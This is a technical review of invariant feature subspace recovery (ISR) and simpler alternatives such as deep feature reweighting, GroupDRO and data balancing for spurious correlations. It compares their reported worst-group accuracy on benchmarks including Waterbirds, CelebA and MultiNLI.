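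Their multi-class test also agrees with the theory. With five spurious dimensions, the formula $\lceil d_s/k \rceil + 1$ gives three environments for three classes and two for five or more. ISR-Multiclass reached the oracle's performance with about that many environments. ISR-Mean, which uses the means of only one class, had a higher error with so few environments.

Additional environments also helped in more recent simulations. *Bayesian Invariance Modeling of Multi-Environment Data* (2025) studies how to select invariant features from a given list, so there is no mixing to undo. Its approximate Bayesian method found exactly the right set at a rate that approached 100% as the number of environments grew. Ordinary regression on all the features kept selecting predictive features that were not invariant.

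### Iterative feature matching

Iterative feature matching, the algorithm of Chen and colleagues, is closer than ISR to the distribution-matching methods that practitioners use with neural networks. It has four steps:

1. Draw a small batch of training environments that the algorithm has not used before.
2. Find the projection with the most dimensions for which the projected features have the same covariance, given the label, in every environment of the batch.
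3. Replace the features with their projection and return to step 1, until only as many dimensions remain as there are invariant features.
4. Fit a classifier to the remaining features, using all the environments.

The algorithm requires the number of invariant features in advance. Step 2 searches for the largest projection because invariant features match in every environment, so there is never a reason to drop them. In practice, Chen and colleagues use gradient descent to reduce the differences between the projected covariances, with a penalty that keeps the directions perpendicular.

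A small example shows why one batch may not be enough. Suppose two independent spurious features have variances 1 and 4 in one environment, and 4 and 1 in another. Neither feature has the same variance in both environments, but the unit direction halfway between them has variance 2.5 in each, so the algorithm keeps it in the first round. If the next batch has variances of 1 and 2 in one environment and 3 and 5 in the other, that direction has variance 1.5 in the first and 4 in the second, and the algorithm drops it.

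ISR-Cov would have removed both features in the first round. The difference between the two covariance matrices has entries −3 and 3 on its diagonal, so no direction has eigenvalue zero. Although the halfway direction has a constant variance, its covariance with the perpendicular direction changes from −1.5 to 1.5, and ISR-Cov uses this change. Iterative matching ignores covariances with directions outside the projection, so it gets less information from each environment and needs more environments.

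The proof depends on the random part of the spurious covariances. Ignoring logarithmic factors, a projection that includes $k$ spurious dimensions can match at most about $d_s/k$ environments, so a modest batch of environments removes at least half the spurious dimensions with high probability. Starting from 32, for example, successive batches leave at most 16, 8, 4 and 2, and a final batch of three environments removes the rest. Each batch must contain new environments, because a projection may match the environments it was fitted to by relying on their particular covariances, but it can't have been fitted to the covariances of new ones.

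Chen and colleagues first tested the algorithm on Gaussian data with 3 invariant and 32 spurious dimensions, using 3 to 15 environments of 1,000 examples each. The best possible classifier using only the invariant features would be about 96% accurate. For a given number of environments, iterative matching had the highest test accuracy of the methods compared. CORAL (correlation alignment), an existing method that matches feature means and covariances while training the classifier, also needed far fewer environments than ERM or IRM.

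Their second dataset, Noised MNIST, adds a row of 28 noise pixels to images of handwritten digits. In training, the average noise pattern depends on the digit, so the noise helps identify the digit. The covariance of the noise differs across the 12 training environments, but the average pattern for each digit stays the same, so ISR-Mean would have no difference in averages to use. At test time, each image gets noise with the average pattern of a randomly chosen digit.

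| Test accuracy on Noised MNIST | One layer of width 24 | Three layers of widths 128, 50 and 24 | Three layers of width 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 58.6% | 56.0% | 62.1% |
| IRM | 59.0% | 56.1% | 62.3% |
| CORAL, matching the last layer | 69.1% | 65.2% | 67.2% |
| CORAL, matching a different subset of environments at each layer | 69.1% | 75.5% | 70.6% |
| CORAL, matching all environments at every layer | 69.1% | 77.9% | 70.4% |

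Chen and colleagues found that feature matching needed fewer environments than ERM and IRM on both datasets. On the Gaussian data, matching the features before training the classifier worked better than doing both together. On Noised MNIST, matching at several layers raised accuracy by up to 13 points. Using a different subset of environments for each layer, as the theory recommends, was almost as accurate as using all of them at every layer and took less computation. Most of the benefit of matching at several layers disappeared when all three layers had the same width instead of getting narrower.

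These results support feature matching in general more than the algorithm in the theorem. Chen and colleagues didn't run that algorithm on Noised MNIST because its matching stage doesn't select features for how well they predict the label, and it would have failed with a neural network. The successful methods in the table are extensions of CORAL, and the proof doesn't cover them. Even the best one's accuracy is well below the roughly 95% or more that small networks usually reach on ordinary MNIST.

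Chen and colleagues also chose the hyperparameters by test accuracy, which someone facing a new environment couldn't do. This probably doesn't explain the advantage over IRM. The search covered 16 combinations of penalty and learning rate for both IRM and CORAL, yet IRM stayed within half a point of ERM. But a practitioner without test data might not find settings that work as well. Chen and colleagues didn't test on a natural-image domain benchmark such as PACS or DomainNet.

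### Features learned by a network

In the next tests, the experimenter still controls the spurious feature, but a network has to learn the representation. Wang and colleagues used a ten-class version of Colored MNIST in which each digit usually has its own colour in training and a random colour at test time. They applied ISR-Multiclass to the last layer of networks trained in four ways, two of which add an information bottleneck, a penalty on the variance of the features.

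| Training method | Average accuracy, before → after ISR | Worst-group accuracy, before → after ISR |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 58.2% → 78.5% | 0.0% → 21.9% |
| ERM with bottleneck | 70.6% → 81.4% | 0.9% → 27.4% |
| IRM | 73.9% → 82.0% | 8.3% → 34.3% |
| IRM with bottleneck | 77.8% → 83.0% | 9.7% → 32.3% |

There are 100 groups, one for each combination of digit and colour. A score of zero means that ERM misclassified every test image in at least one group. ISR improves every network, and for ERM it closes half the gap to the oracle's average of 99.0%. But even with ISR, no network averages more than 83%, and each still misclassifies about two-thirds or more of the images in its worst group. Worst-group accuracy is also noisy, with a standard deviation of 13 points over five runs for ERM with ISR, so the ranking of the four methods on this measure is uncertain.

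The gap is probably not due to too few environments. Wang and colleagues treated each colour as an environment. With ten environments and ten classes, ISR-Multiclass can find up to 90 spurious directions, and colour presumably needs far fewer. On the Linear Unit-Tests, having enough environments was sufficient to match the oracle.

The representation is a more likely cause. Colour was enough to classify most training images, so the ERM network may not have learned the digits' shapes well, and a new final layer can't recover information that the features lack. If the network combines colour and shape nonlinearly, removing linear directions may also leave some colour information behind. Estimation error may also contribute, because some class means come from rare combinations of digit and colour. ISR had higher average accuracy on the IRM features, which suggests that the quality of the representation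 matters, but the experiment doesn't separate these causes.

The remaining gap to the oracle is larger on Rotated Colored Fashion-MNIST, where the task is to predict how far a picture of clothing has been rotated. In training, larger angles go with more red, but at test time colour is unrelated to angle. Wang and colleagues divided the images into environments by their average amount of red, fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-18 and applied ISR-Regression to its 512 features. This reduced the ERM network's worst-group error from 0.291 to 0.270, about a sixth of the way to the oracle's 0.164.

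The size of these errors suggests that the angles were rescaled to run from 0 to 1. If so, the ERM network did no better in its worst group than always guessing the middle, which would give an error of about 0.289 on evenly spread angles. ISR improved it only slightly. MixUp, which trains on weighted averages of pairs of images and needs no environment labels, reached 0.268 without ISR and 0.263 with it. For the IRM network, ISR lowered the worst-group error from 0.277 to 0.273 and left the average error unchanged.

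The result was similar on a table of law students' records. Wang and colleagues resampled the training data so that gender predicted undergraduate grades, then tested on data without that pattern. ISR-Regression raised the worst-group $R^2$ (the share of variation in grades that the model explains) from 0.163 to 0.193 for ERM and from 0.173 to 0.212 for reweighting. An oracle trained on the test set reached 0.299, which probably overstates what any method could achieve.

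### A method with a nonlinear guarantee

If nonlinear mixing is part of the problem, a method designed for it might do better. Lu, Wu and colleagues proposed one in *Invariant Causal Representation Learning for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, with a guarantee that covers nonlinear representations. The method uses a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses the input into a few hidden variables, and then looks for the variables that cause the label.

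An earlier version of the paper, *Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021), reports a test in which a random neural network turns one cause and one spurious variable into ten observed features. There are two training environments and one test environment, each with 1,000 examples. The spurious variable is far noisier in the test environment.

| Mean squared test error | ERM | IRM | Lu and colleagues' method |
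|---|---|---|---|
| Linear mixing | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.01 |
| Nonlinear mixing | 220.8 | 149.6 | 28.2 |

With nonlinear mixing, the new method has less than a fifth of IRM's error, and its results vary much less between runs. Replacing its autoencoder with a standard one raised the error to 1,175, so the autoencoder's special design matters. But the method's error of 28 is still very large. The cause has variance 1 and the label appears to equal the cause exactly, so always predicting the average label would give an error of about 1. If so, the method did far worse than this constant guess with nonlinear mixing. With linear mixing, it did no better than the constant guess, while ERM and IRM made almost no error.

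## How much does subspace recovery raise worst-group accuracy?

On photographs and text, ISR greatly raises the worst-group accuracy of networks trained with ERM. The gain is much smaller for networks trained with GroupDRO, and an ERM network with ISR still does worse than a GroupDRO network without it. Nearly all the evidence comes from the 2022 paper in which Wang and colleagues introduced the method.

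### The three datasets

They used three datasets on which Sagawa and colleagues had earlier tested GroupDRO.

| Dataset | Task | Spurious attribute | Smallest training group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Tell waterbirds from landbirds | Water or land background | 56 waterbirds on land |
| CelebA | Tell blond hair from dark hair | Gender | 1,387 blond men |
| MultiNLI | Decide whether one sentence contradicts another, follows from it or does neither | Presence of a negation word | 1,521 sentences that follow from the other and contain a negation |

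Blond men make up less than 1% of CelebA's roughly 162,000 training images. *Annotation-Free Group Robustness via Loss-Based Resampling* (2023) points out that only the blond class has a spurious correlation with gender. Some hair-colour labels are wrong, which limits the accuracy any classifier can reach.

In MultiNLI, a sentence that contradicts the one it is paired with often contains a word such as "no", "never" or "nothing", so a network can learn to predict a contradiction whenever one of these words appears. It then fails on pairs where the sentence with the negation follows from the other. For example, "Fixing the damage could never be done" follows from a sentence saying that the damage would be impossible to repair.

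### Accuracy before and after ISR

For each dataset, Wang and colleagues trained ten networks with each of three methods, using different random seeds, and then applied ISR to their features. The table gives the average over the ten networks, in percent.

| Dataset and training method | Worst group: original | ISR-Mean | ISR-Cov | Average: original | ISR-Mean | ISR-Cov |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
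| Waterbirds, ERM | 62.9 | 76.1 | 82.5 | 86.7 | 87.9 | 90.5 |
| Waterbirds, reweighting | 87.7 | 88.0 | 88.7 | 91.5 | 91.8 | 91.6 |
| Waterbirds, GroupDRO | 90.8 | 90.4 | 91.0 | 92.0 | 91.7 | 92.3 |
| CelebA, ERM | 46.4 | 55.4 | 79.7 | 95.1 | 94.3 | 90.1 |
| CelebA, reweighting | 84.4 | 90.1 | 88.8 | 91.5 | 91.4 | 91.2 |
| CelebA, GroupDRO | 88.2 | 91.0 | 90.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.2 |
| MultiNLI, ERM | 66.0 | 72.6 | 74.2 | 82.5 | 82.1 | 81.3 |
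| MultiNLI, reweighting | 64.7 | 67.9 | 66.3 | 80.8 | 80.5 | 80.7 |
| MultiNLI, GroupDRO | 78.4 | 79.0 | 78.9 | 81.3 | 81.2 | 81.2 |

On the ERM networks, ISR-Cov raised worst-group accuracy by about 20 points on Waterbirds, 33 on CelebA and 8 on MultiNLI. Average accuracy also rose on Waterbirds, because each kind of bird appears equally often over land and over water in the test set, so a classifier that relies on the background loses accuracy on half of the images. Average accuracy fell on the other two datasets, by five points for ISR-Cov on CelebA. Blond men are so rare in CelebA that classifying more of them correctly barely affects the average. If the test set has the same mix of groups as the training set, ISR-Cov misclassified roughly a dozen or more additional people from other groups for each additional blond man it classified correctly.

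GroupDRO alone balances average and worst-group accuracy better than ERM with ISR-Cov. It scored higher on both measures on Waterbirds and CelebA, and on MultiNLI it had the same average accuracy and a worst-group accuracy four points higher. ISR-Cov closed between 66% and 80% of the gap in worst-group accuracy between ERM and GroupDRO. It takes less computation because it works on an already trained network, while GroupDRO has to train the whole network. Reweighting alone also beat ERM with ISR on Waterbirds and CelebA, but it didn't help on MultiNLI, where ERM with ISR-Cov scored almost ten points higher than reweighting.

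ISR changed the worst-group accuracy of the GroupDRO networks by about half a point or less on Waterbirds and MultiNLI, and ISR-Mean slightly lowered it on Waterbirds. These changes are within the spread between seeds. The gains of two to three points on CelebA are probably real, since ISR was tested on ten networks.

An experiment in *BiasFlow* (2026) suggests that GroupDRO leaves the spurious attribute in the features. When a new, biased final layer replaced the original one on a GroupDRO network, worst-group accuracy was only 40.7%. Since the attribute was still there, the original final layer must have given it little weight. In that case, ISR can add only small gains, because it suppresses a direction that the classifier hardly uses.

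Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds had a standard deviation of 5.4 points across ten ERM networks trained with different seeds, and ISR-Cov reduced it to 0.6. This suggests that the networks' features were about equally good and that the networks differed mainly in how much weight the final layer gave to the background. On CelebA, the standard deviation rose from 2.4 points to 5.0 with ISR-Cov and 6.1 with ISR-Mean, so someone who trains a single network can't count on getting the average gain.

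ISR usually fits a new final layer as well as suppressing spurious directions, and a new layer can help by itself. Wang and colleagues didn't report how much it helps these networks without the suppression. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-Layer Retraining*, discuss gains in worst-group accuracy from retraining the final layer, even on imbalanced held-out data. The benefit is probably smaller for Wang and colleagues, who fitted the new layer to the training data.

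Comparisons with results from other papers need more caution than comparisons within the table. On the standard version of Waterbirds, ERM's worst-group accuracy was 60.0% in Sagawa and colleagues' experiments, 62.9% in the table, 64.9% in *Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation Mitigation* (2025) and 71.3% in *Annotation-Free Group Robustness via Loss-Based Resampling*. That 11-point range is nearly as large as the gain from ISR-Mean.

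### What counts as an environment

In the theorem, an environment is a source of data, and the test environment is new. These experiments instead treat each value of the spurious attribute, such as a land background, as an environment. Every group in the test set therefore also occurs in training, so the experiments don't test whether ISR generalizes to a new environment.

This definition also changes how the background relates to the label. In the linear Gaussian model, the spurious features have mean $+\mu_e$ in one class and $-\mu_e$ in the other, so they help predict the label within each environment. In the land environment of Waterbirds, every image has a land background, so the background doesn't help predict the label. It helps only when the two environments are pooled, because waterbirds make up 1.6% of the land images and 85% of the water images. The theorem's model rules out this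 difference in class proportions, since the positive class has the same probability $\eta$ in every environment.

ISR-Mean can find the background direction anyway. Suppose that the background in environment $e$ adds the same vector $b_e$ to the spurious features of both classes. The class means are then

$$\bar x_e^{+} = A\mu_c + B b_e, \qquad \bar x_e^{-} = -A\mu_c + B b_e.$$

The two waterbird averages therefore differ by $B(b_{\text{water}} - b_{\text{land}})$, the background direction. ISR-Mean compares each class only with itself, so it doesn't need the spurious mean to change sign with the label. Landbirds give the same difference, so a second class adds no new direction here, and the lower environment count for ISR-Multiclass would not apply. Landbirds could still give a less noisy estimate, because 184 of them appear over water and only 56 waterbirds appear over land.

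IRM would fail with environments defined this way. The best classifier for land images assumes from the start that the bird is very likely a landbird, and the best classifier for water images assumes the opposite. A classifier that uses only the bird's features has to make the same assumption everywhere, so it can't be optimal in both environments. IRM's constraint would therefore reject this classifier, which is the intended one, and accept one that also uses the background to choose its assumption, because that classifier can be optimal in both. Balancing the classes within each environment would solve this problem, but then ERM would have no reason to use the background either.

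Environments can also be defined by the strength of the spurious correlation. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (Holstege, Wouters and colleagues, 2026) uses synthetic data in which each group looks the same in training and testing, and only the proportion of examples whose attribute agrees with the label changes. ISR-Mean could also use such environments, but the signal would be weaker. Suppose the attribute moves a feature to $+\gamma$ or $-\gamma$ on average. Splitting the data by attribute puts the two means of a class $2\gamma$ apart. If the attribute instead agrees with the label 95% of the time in one environment and 85% in another, the means of the positive class are $0.9\gamma$ and $0.7\gamma$, so they are only a tenth as far apart. Labelling the background of every photograph therefore gives ISR-Mean a much stronger signal than labelling which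 of two such environments each photograph came from.

ISR-Cov beat ISR-Mean on the ERM networks for all three datasets, which is harder to explain. When the data are split by background, ISR-Cov compares the covariance matrices of land scenes and water scenes by subtracting one from the other. The difference shows the directions in which one kind of scene varies more than the other, and these need not include the direction from land to water. In the model of Holstege and colleagues, the feature varies equally for both values of the attribute, so the difference would be zero and ISR-Cov would find no directions. ISR-Cov may have done better on the ERM networks because it could suppress several directions instead of one.

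MultiNLI departs further from the theorem because it has three classes and ISR-Mean uses the means of only one. Balasubramaniam (2023), in *Efficient invariant feature subspace recovery for domain generalization*, gave this limitation as a reason for developing ISR-Multiclass. But Wang and colleagues (2023) repeat the earlier MultiNLI results and don't report any for ISR-Multiclass.

### Frozen CLIP features

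Wang and colleagues also compared ISR with linear probing on the frozen features of CLIP, which had not learned from the Waterbirds training set.

| Accuracy on Waterbirds | Linear probing | ISR-Mean | ISR-Cov |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst group, ordinary fit | 53.0% | 71.8% | 55.8% |
| Worst group, reweighted fit | 82.5% | 85.1% | 83.3% |
| Average, ordinary fit | 76.4% | 90.3% | 76.8% |
| Average, reweighted fit | 87.4% | 88.2% | 88.1% |

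Linear probing is the control missing from the main experiment, because it fits a new layer without suppressing any direction. ISR-Mean's worst-group accuracy was 19 points higher than linear probing's, so most of its gain probably comes from the suppression. But reweighting the linear probe raised its accuracy by 30 points without ISR, using the same background labels as ISR-Mean and no estimate of a spurious direction. Adding ISR-Mean to the reweighted probe gained less than three more points.

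Class imbalance probably explains much of the difference between ISR-Mean and reweighting. Only 23% of the training images show waterbirds, so a classifier fitted without reweighting is biased towards landbirds even after ISR-Mean has suppressed the background. Reweighting corrects that imbalance and also removes the correlation between bird and background from the data used to fit the classifier.

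ISR-Cov made little difference without reweighting. It correctly classified 358 of the 642 test images in the worst group, compared with 340 for linear probing. One would expect a gain this small if land and water scenes vary about equally in CLIP's features. The reported standard deviations are close to zero only because the features are the same in every run, and they don't measure how well the result would carry over to another pretrained network or dataset.

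Other researchers have removed background information from CLIP without using background labels. *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)* (2024) expresses CLIP's features as combinations of a few named concepts. Removing information about land backgrounds raised a linear probe's accuracy on waterbirds on land from 48% to 60% and lowered its accuracy on landbirds on land by only one point. *From Weights to Concepts* (2026) edits CLIP's weights instead. Deleting components related to backgrounds improved both average and worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds. Both methods required knowing beforehand that the background was the problem.

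Holstege and colleagues offer an explanation for why linear probes favour some spurious features in the first place. Most probes include a penalty on squared weights. In terms of features rescaled to unit variance, that penalty is

$$\tau \sum_j \frac{v_j^2}{\lambda_j},$$

where $v_j$ is the weight on direction $j$, $\lambda_j$ is the original variance along it and $\tau$ sets the strength of the penalty. If the background accounts for much of the variance in the features, the probe can therefore use it cheaply.

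Holstege and colleagues' remedy is whitening, which gives every direction the same variance before the fit. They found that it improved robustness on standard benchmarks, and it needs no labels for the spurious attribute. ISR's scaling relies on the same penalty but uses environment labels to choose which directions to shrink.

### Fewer environment labels

ISR needs environment labels only to estimate the spurious directions. To test how few labels are enough, Wang and colleagues hid the background labels of randomly chosen Waterbirds images and applied ISR to the ERM networks. With 10% of the labels, ISR-Mean reached a worst-group accuracy of 73.4%, less than three points below its result with all of them. With half the labels, ISR-Cov reached 80.9%, compared with 82.5% with all of them.

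The result for ISR-Mean is surprisingly good, given that a random tenth of the labels covers only five or six of the 56 waterbirds on land. A rough estimate of the background direction is apparently enough for most of the gain. However, Wang and colleagues reused the settings and networks from the experiment with all the labels, and they used a labelled validation set to decide when to stop training. Someone with only 10% of the labels would still need such a validation set.

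ISR requires at least one class to appear in both environments. *Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation Mitigation* reports that ERM's worst-group accuracy fell to 46.4% on a version of Waterbirds in which every training bird appears on its usual background. ISR could not run on this version because each class would have a mean and covariance in only one environment, so there would be no second mean or covariance to subtract.

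### Law School

On the law students' records, where the environments are the two genders, ERM with ISR did better than plain GroupDRO, which had a worst-group $R^2$ of 0.172. This is partly because GroupDRO improved on ERM's worst-group $R^2$ by only 0.009. Its average $R^2$ was also lower than ERM's.

The network had only 30 features, which Wang and colleagues reduced to 10, and they removed the spurious direction completely instead of shrinking it. ISR also raised the average $R^2$ of all three networks by 0.015 to 0.018. The worst-group gain on the reweighted network is uncertain because it is smaller than the standard deviation of the result with ISR, which is 0.051.

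### Independent evidence

No one appears to have published an independent replication of these results by December 2026. Papers on domain generalization still cite ISR, including *Moment Alignment* (2025) and *How Many Samples Are Enough for Learning Across Domains?* (2026). But papers that introduce newer methods for the same benchmarks tend to compare them with other baselines. For example, *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) reports the highest worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and CelebA in a comparison that includes GroupDRO and LISA, a method that trains on mixtures of examples. Some researchers also try to avoid the labels that ISR needs. *Project-Probe-Aggregate* (2025) trains linear probes on pretrained image-text models without group labels for the training data.

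The closest independent evidence concerns a different algorithm. *Removing Spurious Concepts from Neural Network Representations via Joint Subspace Estimation* (2023) follows nearly the same steps as ISR on Waterbirds. It starts with a fine-tuned ResNet-50, reduces the features to 300 dimensions with PCA, removes a linear subspace and retrains the final layer. Heat maps of the image regions behind each prediction, made for three random images from each group, showed that the classifier ignored the background when trained with the paper's own method. It still relied on the background with INLP and RLACE, two earlier methods that also remove linear subspaces, so the benefit of removing a subspace depends heavily on how the method estimates it.

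## Do simpler methods with the same labels do as well?

ISR uses the background label of each training image to find a direction to suppress. Simpler methods use the same labels to train a classifier on as many waterbirds over land as over water. No theorem about environments supports these methods, but on Waterbirds and CelebA they do at least as well as ISR applied to an ERM network. On MultiNLI, ISR does better than most of them.

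Every training image already has a class label, so adding its background label determines its group. Environment labels and group labels therefore provide the same information on these benchmarks, though the methods differ in where they need it.

| Method | Group labels on training data | Group labels on validation data |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | None | Optional, for tuning |
| Balancing classes | None | For tuning |
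| Just Train Twice | None | For tuning |
| Balancing groups | All | For tuning |
| GroupDRO | All | For tuning |
| Deep feature reweighting, refitted on validation data | None | For fitting the last layer and for tuning |
| Deep feature reweighting, refitted on training data | All | For tuning |
| ISR | All, or a sample | For deciding when to stop training the network, and possibly for ISR's own settings |

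Just Train Twice trains a network briefly, then trains a second one on data in which the first network's mistakes appear many times over.

### Deep feature reweighting

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, proposed deep feature reweighting (DFR). Its main version has five steps:

1. Train a network on all the training data with ERM, without balancing anything.
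2. Freeze the network and record its last-layer features for the validation set.
3. Keep every validation example from the smallest group, and draw an equal number at random from each other group.
4. Discard the network's final layer and fit a logistic regression to this balanced set.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 ten times with different random draws, and average the weights.

In the balanced set, the background gives no information about the bird, so using it doesn't improve the new classifier's predictions. DFR doesn't require identifying which direction in the features represents the background.

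The fit has one hyperparameter, the strength of an $\ell_1$ penalty, which grows with the absolute size of the weights and sets many of them to zero. On Waterbirds, the penalty raised worst-group accuracy from 87.7% to 92.9%. It matters there because the balanced set has only about 500 images, while the network has 2,048 features.

| Worst-group accuracy | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
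| ERM network | 74.9% | 46.9% | 65.9% |
| DFR, refitted on validation data | 92.9% | 88.3% | 74.7% |
| DFR, refitted on training data | 90.2% | 80.7% | 71.5% |
| The same, with minority groups left out when training the network | 89.9% | 89.0% | 73.0% |
| GroupDRO | 91.4% | 88.9% | 77.7% |

DFR roughly matches GroupDRO on the two image datasets without using group labels on the training data. Its average accuracy on CelebA is four points lower than the ERM network's.

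In the fourth row's version, Kirichenko and colleagues removed the minority groups, such as blond men, from the network's training data and used them only to refit the last layer. On CelebA, this gave a gain of eight points over a network that had trained on those groups. The likely reason is that a network produces unusually clean features for the few minority examples it has already fitted, so those features are a poor guide to new examples. The MultiNLI results fit this explanation, since refitting on validation data worked better than refitting on training data, even though the smallest group has 613 validation examples and 1,521 training examples. ISR may have the same problem, because it estimates its means and covariances, and fits its classifier, on data the network has already fitted.

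DFR can succeed only if the ERM network has learned to recognize the birds. To check this, Kirichenko and colleagues tested networks on the same birds against a plain grey background. A network trained on data like the standard Waterbirds set had a worst-group accuracy of 73.8% on ordinary test images and 93.7% on the grey ones. A network trained on balanced data scored only one point higher on the grey images. Even a network trained without any birds on the wrong background scored 94% on the grey images, compared with 38.4% on ordinary ones. The ERM networks had learned to recognize both bird and background, but the final layer gave the background too much weight.

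*On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2022) extends this test to more problems, again by refitting the last layer on data where the spurious correlation is broken. ERM's features were highly competitive with GroupDRO's. This agrees with ISR's large gains on ERM networks and small gains on GroupDRO networks.

Many of the features used to recognize birds come from pretraining, however. All the networks in the table started from weights trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, or on a large body of text. When Kirichenko and colleagues trained on Waterbirds from random weights, DFR reached only 53.9%. With ImageNet features that had no further training on Waterbirds, it reached 88.7%. The order was reversed on CelebA, where DFR reached 85.0% from random weights and 73.1% with unchanged ImageNet features. Waterbirds, unlike CelebA, has too few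 images for a network to learn useful features from scratch.

### ISR and DFR side by side

The fairest comparison for ISR is DFR refitted on training data, because both use group labels on the training set. Both also started from a pretrained ResNet-50 or BERT.

| Worst-group accuracy | ERM network → with ISR-Cov | ERM network → with DFR on training data |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 62.9% → 82.5% | 74.9% → 90.2% |
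| CelebA | 46.4% → 79.7% | 46.9% → 80.7% |
| MultiNLI | 66.0% → 74.2% | 65.9% → 71.5% |

On CelebA and MultiNLI, ISR and DFR started from almost equally good networks. ISR-Cov and DFR differed by one point on CelebA, far less than the spread between runs. On MultiNLI, ISR-Cov was nearly three points ahead of DFR, about one standard deviation of ISR-Cov's own result. ISR-Mean was 25 points behind DFR on CelebA and one point ahead on MultiNLI.

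The Waterbirds results don't match in the same way, because DFR began with a network 12 points better. The better starting network may not explain the whole gap. When Kirichenko and colleagues varied the training settings, the version of DFR that uses validation data stayed between 88.0% and 93.1%, even when the starting network was at 24.1%. But they didn't repeat this test for the version that uses training data.

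The tuning also differs. Wang and colleagues used early stopping, while Kirichenko and colleagues did not. Kirichenko and colleagues chose DFR's penalty and class weights by worst-group validation accuracy, and it is unclear whether Wang and colleagues chose ISR's settings the same way. With those reservations, estimating the spurious subspace gave no clear advantage over fitting a classifier to balanced data.

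### Balancing the training data

An even simpler approach is to balance the groups and then train the whole network as usual. In *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) compared subsampling, which discards examples until every group is the size of the smallest, with reweighting, which here means drawing from each group equally often. They also tested balancing only the classes, which needs no group labels.

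They tried 50 random hyperparameter combinations for every method, ran each combination five times, and selected the one with the highest worst-group accuracy on the validation set. The averages below also include CivilComments, where the task is to detect toxic online comments and the spurious attribute is whether a comment mentions an identity such as a religion. The last column shows the average when they selected by overall validation accuracy instead, which requires no group labels.

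| Worst-group accuracy | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | Average of four datasets | Average, selected without group labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 85.5% | 79.7% | 67.6% | 73.5% | 57.9% |
| Just Train Twice | 85.6% | 75.6% | 67.5% | 74.1% | 54.4% |
| Class subsampling | 82.4% | 79.9% | 64.9% | 69.6% | 45.2% |
| Class reweighting | 86.1% | 82.9% | 68.0% | 76.2% | 63.1% |
| Group subsampling | 89.1% | 85.6% | 68.9% | 78.8% | 68.4% |
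| Group reweighting | 87.6% | 84.3% | 69.6% | 78.4% | 61.2% |
| GroupDRO | 87.1% | 86.9% | 78.0% | 80.5% | 65.6% |

Group subsampling on Waterbirds keeps 56 images from each of four groups, or 224 of the original 4,795. A network trained on these 224 images had the highest accuracy of the methods compared on Waterbirds. The average epoch time across the datasets was about a seventh of GroupDRO's.

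The ERM row is perhaps a bigger problem for ISR. ERM, trained without group labels but tuned on group-labelled validation data, matched ISR-Cov on CelebA and beat it by three points on Waterbirds. The comparison isn't like-for-like, because Wang and colleagues took their hyperparameters from earlier work instead of searching for the best ones. Still, careful tuning and ISR can each improve results by roughly the same amount. No published result shows how much ISR would add to an ERM network tuned this thoroughly.

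Balancing does well except on MultiNLI, where GroupDRO beat the best balancing method by more than eight points. Idrissi and colleagues suggest that the correlation with negation is too mild to justify balancing the data so aggressively, since only a small share of the sentences contain negation words. Subsampling every group to the size of the smallest of the six discards about 96% of the data. ISR-Cov keeps all the data and only shrinks some feature directions, which may be why it did comparatively well on this dataset.

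Subsampling and reweighting look equivalent, but they behave differently in a large network. If a linear classifier can separate the training examples perfectly, logistic regression without a penalty converges to the classifier with the widest margin:

$$\hat w = \arg\max_{\lVert w\rVert = 1}\ \min_i\ y_i\, w^\top x_i .$$

Multiplying each example's loss by a positive number doesn't change this solution, because the formula depends only on the closest examples and not on their weights. Subsampling can change it by removing some of those examples. Reweighting therefore needs a penalty or early stopping to have a lasting effect. The experimental results are consistent with this linear theory. When Idrissi and colleagues allowed only weak regularization, group reweighting lost 12.0 points on average and GroupDRO lost 10.3, while group subsampling lost 1.5. *The Group Robustness is in the Details*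 (2024) reports that the gains from balancing classes by upsampling or upweighting can also vanish as training continues.

The last column of the table shows how much the benchmark results depend on group labels in the validation set. GroupDRO averaged 65.6% with group labels in training but not in validation, while ERM averaged 73.5% with group labels only in validation. When choosing between methods, then, whether group labels were used to select the model matters more than whether the algorithm used them in training.

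### Twenty algorithms and twelve datasets

*Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) is the broadest comparison of this kind, covering 20 algorithms and 12 datasets with more than 10,000 trained models. The datasets include chest X-rays and clinical notes as well as the usual photographs and sentences. The algorithms include IRM and CORAL but not ISR.

They distinguish four kinds of subpopulation shift. To see which part of a network matters for each, they balanced either the data used to train the features or the data used to train the final classifier. The table shows the change in worst-group accuracy relative to ERM.

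| Kind of shift | Difference between training and test data | Balancing for the classifier | Balancing for the features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious correlation | An attribute predicts the label only in training | +8.1 | −0.3 |
| Class imbalance | Some labels are rare in training | +11.9 | −0.2 |
| Attribute imbalance | Some attribute values are rare in training | 0.0 | +1.1 |
| Attribute generalization | Some attribute values never occur in training | −0.4 | −0.4 |

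The substantial gains from balancing came through the last layer, which supports the strategy that DFR and ISR share. But neither kind of balancing helped when the test data contained an attribute value missing from training. On Living17, which has this kind of shift, worst-group accuracy was 27.7% for ERM and 26.3% for DFR. This kind of shift is the closest to domain generalization, the subject of the theorem behind ISR, but ISR's own benchmarks don't test this shift.

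Yang and colleagues report their main results in a harder setting than the earlier papers used, with no group labels in training or validation. In this setting, methods that normally balance groups balance classes instead. Averaged over the 12 datasets, ERM reached 59.9%, GroupDRO 64.5% and DFR 66.2%. Refitting the last layer on the training data with balanced classes did almost as well as DFR, at 66.1%.

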